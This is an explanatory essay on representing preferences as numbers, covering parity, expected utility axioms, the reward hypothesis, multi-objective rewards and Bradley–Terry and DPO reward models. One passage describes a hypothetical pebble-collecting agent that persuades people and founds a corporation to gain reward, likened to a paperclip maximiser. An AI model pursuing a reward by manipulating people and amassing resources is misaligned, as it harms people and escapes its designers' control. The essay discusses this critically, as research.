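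Each traveller's preferences could be written as numbers, for example 4, 3, 2 and 1. The relation of being better includes only the rankings that both travellers share. It cannot be written as one number per trip, for the same reason that no single score per trip could fit the person with unranked trips in the original example. A set of utilities also requires unanimity, ranking one option above another only when every scoring function in the set scores it higher.

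For any pair of options, a person can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or leave them unranked. Each of these attitudes is either permissible or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Rabinowicz assumes that at least one attitude is always permissible, and so 15 remain. The most familiar relations are these:

| Relation between x and y | Permissible attitudes | Number of the 15 |
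|---|---|---|
| x is better | only preferring x | 1 |
| x is worse | only preferring y | 1 |
| equally good | only indifference | 1 |
| on a par | preferring x and preferring y, with or without the other two | 4 |
| incomparable | only leaving them unranked | 1 |

Most of the other seven have no ordinary name. For instance, it may be permissible to prefer x or to be indifferent, but not to prefer y or to leave the pair unranked. Rabinowicz would say that x is at least as good as y in this case, although it is neither better nor equally good. This departs from the usual definition, where "at least as good" means "better or equally good".

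Some of the 15 may never occur. For example, if indifference is permissible whenever both preferences are, then none that permit both preferences but forbid indifference can occur. David Braddon-Mitchell gave Rabinowicz a joking counterexample: one may prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy or the reverse, but nobody who knows both could rationally be indifferent.

A table showing which attitudes are permissible for each pair of options can also leave out requirements on how preferences fit together. For example, Monet, Cézanne and Mondrian may all be on a par as painters, but Monet and Cézanne are much alike, so perhaps anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian should also prefer Cézanne to Mondrian. The table would not contain this requirement. Three options allow 29 patterns of preference, counting those with gaps: 19 with no ties, nine with one tied pair and one with all three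 level. Any non-empty set of these patterns could be the permissible set, so there are more than 536 million possibilities. Rabinowicz counts 28 patterns, one too few, and calls his smaller total of possibilities "staggering".

The permissible rankings look much like the acceptable weightings in the vagueness theory, and the two theories could use the same collection of rankings. They differ on what follows when the rankings disagree about x and y. On the vagueness theory, it is neither true nor false that x is better. On Rabinowicz's view, it is false that x is better, and true that x and y are on a par. Both theories fit the four trips equally well, so the choice between them depends on whether the rankings are rival answers to a single question about value, or attitudes that different people may permissibly have.

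Chang has used a similar model, in which each scoring function is a legitimate evaluation of the options. Rabinowicz finds this puzzling because, if x and y are on a par, an evaluation of x as better is incorrect and so doesn't seem legitimate. By contrast, two people can have opposite preferences without making contradictory claims.

### From choosing to favouring

Rabinowicz at first understood a preference as a disposition to choose on the basis of reasons, but he later came to think that this caused several problems. Transitivity seems to be part of the meaning of "better", yet people can be disposed to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If preferences are dispositions to choose, only rationality requires them to be transitive, so the transitivity of "better" rests on a requirement that somebody could dispute.

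Another problem was finding examples of incomparable things. On the original definition, two things are incomparable only if people are required to have no reasoned disposition to choose between them. A person may often leave a conflict of reasons unresolved, but it is strange to say that she must. Rabinowicz considers *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother has to decide which of her children will be saved. Perhaps she must not decide by weighing reasons for saving one child against those for saving the other. But that looks like a moral requirement, and we can infer little from it about the value of the options. The definition also had trouble with the preference for Mozart over Haydn, since nobody can literally choose a composer.

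His solution, which also appears in *Value Relations Revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012), is to treat preference as a difference between two separate attitudes. A person favours each thing to some degree, by liking it, admiring it or responding to it in some other way, and she prefers one thing to another if she favours it more. Preferences are then transitive by definition, because if she favours A more than B and B more than C, she favours A more than C. The definitions of better, equally good, on a par and incomparable stay the same.

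The degrees need not be numbers, and some may not be comparable. Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa both deserve admiration, but Rabinowicz thinks the two kinds of admiration are so different that neither is greater in degree, nor are they equal. If the degrees are incomparable in every permissible way of favouring the two people, then the two are incomparable in value. Attitudes of different kinds can sometimes be compared, though. Someone who admires one thing enormously and is lukewarm about another may well favour the first more. Andersson and Green Werkmäster think many people might believe that all attitudes share one scale of intensity, and anyone who believes this would reject the example of Newton and Mother Teresa. The new account allows for incomparability but doesn't prove that any two things are incomparable.

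The new account also has a drawback, because it makes choices less direct evidence of preferences than they were on the old account. If preferences are transitive by definition, nobody can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A at the same time. People can still choose in this pattern, but then either their degrees of favouring must have changed between choices or their choices did not follow what they favoured.

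Another objection is that someone who judges two options to be on a par may not be able to consistently prefer one. Suppose a woman judges a teaching job and another job to be on a par. She thinks that neither is better and that it is permissible to prefer either. If preferring the teaching job involves comparing the reasons and finding those for teaching stronger, she seems to be treating it as better after all. Rabinowicz credits the objection to Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud, and Mauro Rossi pressed an objection of this kind in 2017.

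One answer is that there may be several justified ways to weigh the reasons. The woman may give more weight to free time than to salary, and so prefer teaching, while accepting that she could just as reasonably have weighed them differently. Rabinowicz thinks the new account makes the question easier to answer. On this account, the woman favours the two jobs to different degrees, and neither attitude is a comparison of the two. She can therefore consistently favour one more while denying that it is better.

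These answers work only if a preference is something other than a judgement about which option is better. If a preference is such a judgement, a view that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention, then anyone who prefers one of two things that are on a par is mistaken, so opposite preferences could not both be correct. The definition of "better" would also be circular.

Degrees of attitude bring back quantity in a limited sense, because a person can have more or less of an attitude. But Rabinowicz assumes only that some degrees are greater than others, and he is willing to ignore any further information about their sizes. He also allows that people may be able to find out the degrees only by comparing their attitudes with one another. Numbers can record the order of a person's degrees only when all of them are comparable.

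The model doesn't require goodness to be an amount. Each option would have one exact degree of goodness only if every permissible way of favouring the options gave it the same degree, on a scale where all degrees are comparable. The model allows this as a special case, which would suit a hedonist who thinks that exactly one degree of desire fits each pleasure. But options that are on a par can't have exact degrees of goodness.

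### Measuring agreement

Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz later proposed another use of numbers, degrees of commensurability, which measure how close two options come to standing in one of the usual relations. Suppose there are ten equally weighted permissible rankings. If nine of them place x above y, x is not better than y, but it comes close. If five favour x and five favour y, neither option is close to being better. They are not close to being equally good either, since equality would require indifference in every ranking. If there are infinitely many permissible rankings, somebody has to decide how to weight different groups of them, and the degree depends on that decision.

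A degree of this kind measures agreement among rankings, not how much better one option is. For example, all ten rankings might place a trip with a one-dollar bonus above the same trip without it, while only nine place a wonderful holiday above a dull one.

Nor can one always turn these degrees into a score for each option. Suppose there are three permissible rankings of a painting, a poem and a song, and all count equally:

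- painting, poem, song
- poem, song, painting
- song, painting, poem

Two of the three rankings put the painting above the poem, two put the poem above the song, and two put the song above the painting. If a work had to score higher whenever most rankings favoured it, the painting would have to score higher than the poem, the poem higher than the song, and the song higher than the painting. No three numbers can meet all three conditions, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

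## When can preferences be written as one number without loss?

If a person's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, she can represent them by numbering the options in order of preference. But these ordinal scores don't determine how she should choose between risky options. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that if someone prefers x to y and y to z, her ranking doesn't settle whether she should take y for certain or a coin toss between x and z. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore started from preferences over lotteries, which give each outcome with a known probability.

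### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write A ≽ B when a person prefers lottery A to lottery B or is indifferent between them, and A ~ B when she is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any C and any p between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
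- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some probability p.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates independence with fruit. Suppose one coin gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another coin with the same weighting gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. If you prefer an apple to a banana, independence requires you to prefer the first coin, because the coins differ only in what you get on heads. If you also prefer a banana to chocolate, continuity requires that some gamble between an apple and chocolate be exactly as good to you as a banana for certain.

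A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The usual proof constructs this function. For example, if the apple has utility 1 and the chocolate has utility 0, and you are indifferent between a banana and a 60 per cent chance of an apple (with chocolate otherwise), then the banana has utility 0.6. An even chance of an apple or chocolate has utility 0.5, so you prefer the banana to that gamble.

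The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If the apple had 100 and the chocolate 20, the banana would have 68, and every comparison would come out the same. For any positive a and any b, au + b represents the same preferences as u, and no other function does. Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale, like temperature.

### What the utilities measure

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a utility function an "encoding" of preferences. This claims less than calling it a measure of goodness, which an interval scale can resemble. The construction supports their description, because the banana's 0.6 came from the gambles you would accept.

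Suppose goodness is pleasure, and a short holiday gives 50 units of it, a long one 100, and staying at home none. A cautious traveller may prefer the short holiday to an even chance of the long one or staying at home. She can satisfy all four axioms, but on a scale where home scores 0 and the long holiday 100, her utility for the short one must be above 50. It might be 70, while a bolder traveller's might be 30. Each utility function represents its owner's preferences perfectly, but neither matches the amounts of pleasure.

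Bowling and colleagues show that the axioms give strength of preference a meaning. A person prefers A to B by as much as she prefers C to D if she is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. But this defines strength by her attitude to gambles. Treating her utilities as amounts of goodness requires a further premise, such as that a rational person always maximises the average amount of goodness. A defender of the quantity claim may accept that premise and call the cautious traveller irrational, but the premise doesn't follow from the theorem. The axioms also don't require preferences to be fitting, so someone who consistently prefers that other people suffer can still have a utility function.

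### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number as its reward. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Sutton's proposal is a version of the representation claim, applied to sequences of events.

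Bowling and colleagues tried to determine exactly what the proposal assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. The environment determines only which histories can occur. One policy, or rule for choosing actions, is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the lottery over histories it produces is always at least as good as the other's.

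If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and we can define the reward for a further step t as the increase in utility, u(h·t) − u(h). The hypothesis then holds trivially. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require remembering the whole history. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

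To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Each step t has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A,

where t·A is A with the step t placed in front. In effect, placing t in front multiplies the strength of any preference between A and B by γ(t). When γ(t) is 1, both sides are even gambles, and the person doesn't mind which of the two histories the step delays.

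The reward formula follows in a few lines. Take the utility of both sides and multiply by 1 + γ(t):

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. For any history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Bowling and colleagues prove that such a representation exists exactly when preferences satisfy all five axioms. If three steps have rewards 5, 4 and 10, and the discount γ is always 0.5, the history has utility 5 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 9.5. If γ is always 1, the utility is the plain sum, 19. On this account, the person's preferences determine the discount, although engineers often choose it for convenience.

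Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar formula from a condition they call memorylessness, which says that the past never changes a person's preferences between possible futures. A traveller who wants mountains after a week in a city, and a city after a week in the mountains, violates this condition if only her present location counts as her state. Their formula is u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, so a step can magnify what comes later. Plain sums need a stronger condition, additivity, which allows one to improve each part of a history separately. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn researchers who infer rewards from behaviour that a reward function may capture an agent's preferences poorly unless those preferences meet the conditions for plain sums.

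### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice must choose rewards that will lead Bob, a learning agent, to do a task she has in mind. She might want him to walk across a grid in one direction, but not care which direction he picks. If Bob's state records only his position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

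A smaller task of the same kind shows why. Suppose Bob visits two rooms in turn, each with a red and a green button, and Alice wants him to press red in one room and green in the other. Let red and green earn a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second. For both acceptable policies to be best, they must have the same top total, M:

a + d = b + c = M.

The totals for pressing the same colour twice are a + c and b + d. They also add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M, so both equal M. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies best therefore makes the unacceptable ones equally good.

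Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom, since Alice's preference between red and green in the second room depends on what Bob did in the first. Adding Bob's earlier press to his state and rewarding him for changing colour fixes the problem. This fix doesn't work for another of Abel and colleagues' examples. Alice may care what Bob would do in a room that he never enters, but two policies that differ only there produce the same history, and so the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that goals concern histories. But people do have such preferences. For example, someone may value a friend partly because he would never betray her, even if he never gets the chance.

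Abel and colleagues also measured how common inexpressible tasks are. They typically used small environments with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less similar. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

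In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or what could happen as well as what does. Bowling and colleagues state the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than calling it true or false. Much of the disagreement is over whether one may enlarge the agent's state to satisfy these conditions, and whether goals that still violate them are legitimate.

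### Without completeness: a set of utilities

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's own remark that it was "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness, found the axiom hard to accept even as a norm. Whether rationality demands completeness is a separate question from how to represent preferences that lack it.

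Aumann looked for a single utility function that scores A above B whenever the person prefers A to B. The function may also score A above B when she has not ranked them, so a reader cannot tell from the scores alone which differences reflect a preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how a set of utility functions can avoid this loss. A ≽ B holds exactly when every function in the set scores A at least as high as B.

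Two functions are enough for the person with gaps in her preferences among the four trips:

| Trip | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| x+ (Australia with the bonus) | 4 | 2 |
| x (Australia) | 3 | 1 |
| y+ (South Africa with the bonus) | 2 | 4 |
| y (South Africa) | 1 | 3 |

One function matches the ranking of the traveller drawn to Australia, and the other matches that of the traveller drawn to South Africa. Requiring both to agree reproduces all six of her attitudes and also covers new gambles. For example, an even chance of x+ or y+ averages 3 on both functions, while an even chance of x or y averages 2 on both, so she prefers the gamble with the bonuses even though she cannot rank the countries.

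According to *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), a person's preferences determine such a set only in a qualified sense. For example, adding the average of the two functions to the table wouldn't change the preferences represented, because the average agrees with the two functions whenever they agree with each other. So we can't assume that each function stands for one of her values, such as adventure or comfort.

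A set of utility functions also loses Rabinowicz's distinction between options that are on a par and options that are incomparable. Each function ranks every pair of options, so the set represents both cases as disagreement between functions.

A single reward function cannot represent either case. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that expressing a goal as a reward function forces it to satisfy the axioms, including completeness. They ask what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast, and urge researchers to consider other ways of describing goals.

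### Without continuity: lexical utilities

A lexical ranking compares options by the most important consideration and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letters before their second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem about such rankings. Hausner showed that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms but not continuity, each lottery can be given a list of numbers instead of a single number, and comparing the lists lexically gives the person's ranking. Such utilities are non-Archimedean, meaning no multiple of a lesser good outweighs the greater one.

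Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. One number per outcome cannot represent this. Suppose a good meal has utility 1, a poor meal 0, and a fatal accident −K. A good meal with a chance ε of the accident has expected utility

(1 − ε) − εK,

which is above 0 whenever ε is less than 1/(K + 1). If K is 999,999, the person would accept any risk below one in a million for the sake of a better meal. A larger K lowers the threshold but never removes it. With two numbers, the probability of safety and the expected quality of the meal, the problem disappears. In a four-step planning example, Shakerinava and colleagues describe an agent that gives up a high reward when another route is safer, and pursues the reward when both routes are equally safe.

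Some lexical rankings cannot be written as one number, even when there is no risk. Suppose safety and comfort can each take any value from 0 to 1, and safety always comes first. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of comfort. Every stretch would contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of safety than there are fractions, so no numbering works.

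Few people seem to give safety this absolute priority in practice, since they will drive across town for dinner. An agent that did might rarely consider anything else, because almost any two actions carry slightly different risks. Over a limited range, a single number can also reproduce the lexical ranking. Suppose any two unequal risks differ by at least one in a million, and everything else adds between 0 and 1 to an option's utility. Then a penalty of more than a million per unit of risk gives the same ranking. A single number fails to reproduce it only when risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

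### Without independence: limits on averages

Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as it can while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. A fast plan makes 10 deliveries with a safety score of −1, and a slow plan makes 4 with a score of 0. The firm prefers the slow plan because the fast one breaks the rule. The firm could also mix either plan evenly with a very safe plan that makes 2 deliveries with a score of 1. The mixture with the fast plan averages 6 deliveries and a score of 0, while the mixture with the slow plan averages 3 deliveries and a score of 0.5. Both mixtures meet the rule, so the firm prefers the one with the fast plan, and this reversal violates independence.

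Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that goals with constraints of this kind can violate continuity too. If preferences violate only independence, it may still be possible to rank lotteries by giving each one a number. But that number will no longer be the average of the numbers given to the lottery's outcomes, so maximising expected reward will not reproduce the preferences.

The firm could avoid the reversal by minimising the chance of breaking the rule and counting deliveries only to break ties. It would then satisfy independence but violate continuity, because its ranking would be lexical. A designer who wants a strict safety limit may therefore have to give up one of the two axioms.

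### Without transitivity: no single score

If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no numerical score u can represent her preferences, since it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

Single scores can still work under a milder failure, in which only indifference is intransitive. The coffee drinker who cannot taste one grain of sugar is indifferent between cups that differ by one grain, but she prefers the less sweet of two cups when the difference is large enough, say more than fifty grains. We can represent her preferences by scoring each cup by its grains of sugar, as long as we treat smaller differences as indifference.

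Cycles need a more complicated rule. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* gives a representation for preferences that satisfy independence but not necessarily transitivity or continuity, in the spirit of earlier work by Kazuhiro Hara, Efe Ok and Gil Riella. They used several groups of utility functions, where A ≽ B if every function in at least one group scores A at least as high as B. The cycle among the painting, the poem and the song fits this form if each of the three rankings becomes a utility function and each pair of functions forms a group. For each preference in the cycle, both functions in one group then score the preferred work higher. This still represents the preferences with numbers, but it needs three for each work.

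### What weighted sums miss

Developers often combine several objectives by taking a weighted sum. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weights of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weighting selects (4, 4). Yet neither of the other policies dominates it, meaning that neither does at least as well on both objectives and better on one.

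The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) notes that weighted sums cannot select policies on the parts of this front that curve inwards. If the third policy had scored (6, 6), equal weights would have selected it.

The example counts against weighted sums, but other ways of scoring a policy with a single number can still work. Scoring each policy by the lower of its two results gives 0, 0 and 4, which selects the third policy. However, the lower of two running totals isn't a sum of separate rewards for each step, so a learning agent would have to keep track of how much it had achieved on each objective.

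Whether (4, 4) is worth selecting depends on whether only averages matter. Tossing a coin between the first two policies gives an average of (5, 5), which is better on both objectives. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that weighted sums reach only the convex hull of the achievable scores, the set of averages that such mixing can produce. Someone who cares only about averages loses nothing by ignoring (4, 4). But suppose the objectives are a patient's pain relief and her alertness. The coin toss leaves her either in pain or barely conscious, and a doctor could reasonably prefer moderate results on both. The doctor's preferences can still satisfy all four axioms, with each outcome's utility equal to the lower of its two scores.

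Bao and colleagues also object that a weighted sum lets a high score on one objective offset a serious failure on another. With equal weights, a reply that scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets the same total as one that scores 5 for each.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about the location. The paper distinguishes this hypothesis, about which abilities an agent develops by pursuing a reward, from Sutton's earlier one, about which goals rewards can represent.

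Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. Researchers had previously treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero discovered new openings and learned to balance local battles against the whole board, with no separate reward for either. Silver and colleagues add that one number can also represent weighted combinations of objectives, attitudes to risk, and human feedback on goals that nobody can define in advance. They also argue that methods designed for special cases, such as problems with several objectives, do not usually generalise, while a solution to the general problem would cover them all.

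Vamplew and colleagues reverse this last argument. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists also cover single rewards, but not vice versa. They also argue that animals pursue many objectives. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal seeks food, water, warmth and company, and it responds to pain at once but can put off eating. Some brain regions may value these things on a common scale, but their relative values vary with the animal's condition.

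The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks, because a scalar reward can vary with circumstances too. Food can give a larger reward when the animal is hungry, and the reward is still Markov if hunger is part of the animal's state. An agent with several rewards, such as one that scores actions on five objectives, also still needs a rule for choosing an action. A single utility function can represent the resulting preferences unless the rule violates one of the four axioms, as a lexical rule does.

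Separate rewards are useful even when one number could represent the final ranking. If people change the weights, an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly, whereas an agent that has seen only totals may have to relearn. People can also see which objective the agent sacrificed. Vamplew and colleagues think this matters for safety, because designers are unlikely to choose the right trade-offs the first time and people disagree about what they should be.

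Vamplew and colleagues develop the point with an example from Silver and colleagues, who imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and found a corporation to get more pebbles. Silver and colleagues present this as a sign of how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that uses all available resources to make paperclips. The two readings are compatible, because a reward can be enough to produce great ability and still poorly represent what anyone values.

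Giving such an agent several objectives would not make it safe if its designers left out something important, and Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach may not keep a superhuman system under control. They claim more modestly that it can help with unfamiliar trade-offs. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system represents the two separately, it can detect that it lacks a way to weigh them, and stop the line or ask a person.

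## What does a reward model trained on comparisons leave out?

A chatbot's reward model usually gives each reply only one score, unlike the factory's control system, which represents safety and production separately. Most developers fit the reward model's scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model.

### The formula and the loss

Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person chooses A over B is

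P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Equal scores give each reply a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2.2 points gives it 90 per cent.

If a person chose reply W over reply L, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(r(W) − r(L)).

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave W a 90 per cent chance and 2.30 if it gave W a 10 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all the records.

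The Bradley–Terry formula comes from an older theory of choice, which researchers first applied to judgements of sensations and to choices about how to travel around a city. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that, in this theory, a person perceives each option's true score plus a random error and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the formula. The theory assumes that her underlying preferences are complete and transitive, so it has to treat any choice that conflicts with the scores as an error.

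### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model, but it still relies on scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the last stage of RLHF. Write π_ref for the first-stage model and β for the size of the penalty on moving away from it. The best policy π then gives each reply A the probability

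π(A) = π_ref(A) exp(r(A)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities of all the replies add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(A) = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) + β log Z.

Since Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, it cancels when we subtract one score from another. DPO puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons:

−log σ(β log(π(W)/π_ref(W)) − β log(π(L)/π_ref(L))).

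Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of W and halved the probability of L. W's score is then higher than L's by log 4, so the predicted chance that a person chooses W is 80 per cent. Anyone with access to the models from before and after training can calculate this score for any reply. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent every reward function that the Bradley–Terry model allows, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect comparisons.

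*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) says that RLHF makes two approximations. It turns judgements about pairs into scores for single replies, and it relies on the reward model's scores for replies unlike those in the training data. DPO avoids the second but still makes the first.

### Fitting three trips

Suppose developers ask people to choose between pairs of three of the four holidays: Australia (x), Australia with the bonus (x+) and South Africa (y). They collect equally many comparisons of each pair. People choose x+ over x 90 per cent of the time, x over y 50 per cent, and x+ over y 55 per cent.

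The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce these rates. Under the model, the odds for two pairs multiply to give the odds for the third. The odds of x+ against x are 9 to 1, and the odds of x against y are 1 to 1, so x+ should beat y at odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time. Other formulas based on score differences would also fail, because if x and y have the same score, x+ must beat both equally often.

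The scores with the lowest loss are about 0.73 for x+, −0.51 for x and 0 for y:

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| x+ over x | 90% | 78% |
| x over y | 50% | 38% |
| x+ over y | 55% | 67% |

People chose x and y equally often, but the scores imply that they prefer y. More comparisons would not correct this, because the same choice rates would produce the same scores.

This happens because the best fit matches each trip's total wins, not the result of each pairing. In 100 comparisons of each pair, x+ wins 90 + 55 = 145 times, and the model also predicts 145 wins (78 + 67). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that when every pair is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank options by their average chance of beating the others. This is the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. Here the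 averages are 72.5 per cent for x+, 47.5 for y and 30 for x. Plain Australia (x) comes last because it was compared with a better version of itself, whereas South Africa (y) was not.

Suppose the comparisons also include y+, South Africa with the bonus, and people treat the two countries alike. They choose a bonus trip over the same country's plain trip 90 per cent of the time and over the other country's plain trip 55 per cent of the time, and they choose evenly between the two bonus trips. The fitted scores of x and y are then equal, so the preference for y disappears. But the model predicts that people choose x+ 72.5 per cent of the time over either x or y, when the true rates are 90 and 55. The model's errors therefore depend on which trips the developers happened to include.

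Later training can turn a small error in the scores into a large difference in behaviour. With the three-trip scores, the best policy multiplies the odds of recommending y rather than x by exp(0.51/β), which is about 160 if β is 0.1. A chatbot that originally recommended the two plain trips equally often would then recommend South Africa almost every time, even though people were evenly split between the two.

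### Adding ties

Developers could let people report a tie. In practice they often discard close comparisons, as the developers of Meta's Llama 3 did when they used DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, instead adapt a method that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge may be unable to perceive a small difference, so she should declare a winner only when the difference she perceives exceeds a threshold α:

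P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − α).

The chance of a tie is one minus the two replies' chances of winning. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, so that two replies with equal scores tie half the time.

If we ignore random error, a threshold of 1 can represent the preferences among three of the trips. Let the Australian trips x and x+ score 0 and 1.5, and let South Africa (y) score 0.75. Then x+ is preferred to x because its score is higher by 1.5, which exceeds the threshold. South Africa's score differs from each Australian trip's by only 0.75, so both comparisons are ties.

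No scores work for all four trips. Each bonus trip must lead the plain trip to the same country by more than the threshold t, so

(x+ − x) + (y+ − y) > 2t,

where the letters now stand for scores. Rearranging the left side gives

(x+ − y) + (y+ − x) > 2t.

At least one of these two leads must exceed t, so the model implies that she prefers one of the bonus trips to the other country's plain trip, but she has no such preference. The threshold in effect gives every trip an interval of the same width, and fails for the same reason as Gert's Range Rule. Adding random error does not help. If each bonus trip beats its own plain version 90 per cent of the time, Rao and Kupper's formula implies that at least one bonus trip beats the other country's plain trip at least 90 per cent of the time.

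The threshold also gives the wrong explanation for the three trips it can represent. It treats a tie as a difference too small to notice, but a person who cannot rank Australia against South Africa can easily tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse, but the versions that allow for ties could use the same pairs without this loss. However, no person labelled any of the ties. For translation, a model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and the two with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure counted as a tie. The ties were chosen to be nearly equal on one scale, so the experiments do not show how the method would handle replies that people cannot rank. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which makes a similar change to the Bradley–Terry model, also lacked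 human-labelled ties, because they are slow and expensive to collect.

### What a 50 per cent rate can hide

If people choose x and y equally often, they may be indifferent between them, find them impossible to rank and pick arbitrarily, click carelessly, or belong to two groups with opposite preferences. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to comparisons of this pair gives x and y equal scores in all four cases.

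Comparisons with x+ can separate some of the cases. Suppose attentive people choose x+ over x 90 per cent of the time.

| Why x and y split evenly | x+ over x | x+ over y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent between x and y | 90% | about 90% |
| Nobody can rank x and y, and people pick arbitrarily | 90% | about 50% |
| People click carelessly | about 50% | about 50% |
| Half firmly prefer each country | 90% | about 50% |

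This is the small-improvement test applied to choice rates. The rates in the three-trip example, 90 and 55 per cent, are evidence against indifference and carelessness, unless people make more errors when they compare different countries. But developers cannot tell from these rates whether people are picking arbitrarily or have firm preferences that differ. They would have to ask the same people several times to find out. Someone who firmly prefers Australia should keep choosing it, while someone who picks arbitrarily may switch.

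Even then, the choices would not show whether the trips are on a par. On Rabinowicz's account, they are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one, and in that case one might expect the population to be divided. But the rates would be the same if half the population were mistaken.

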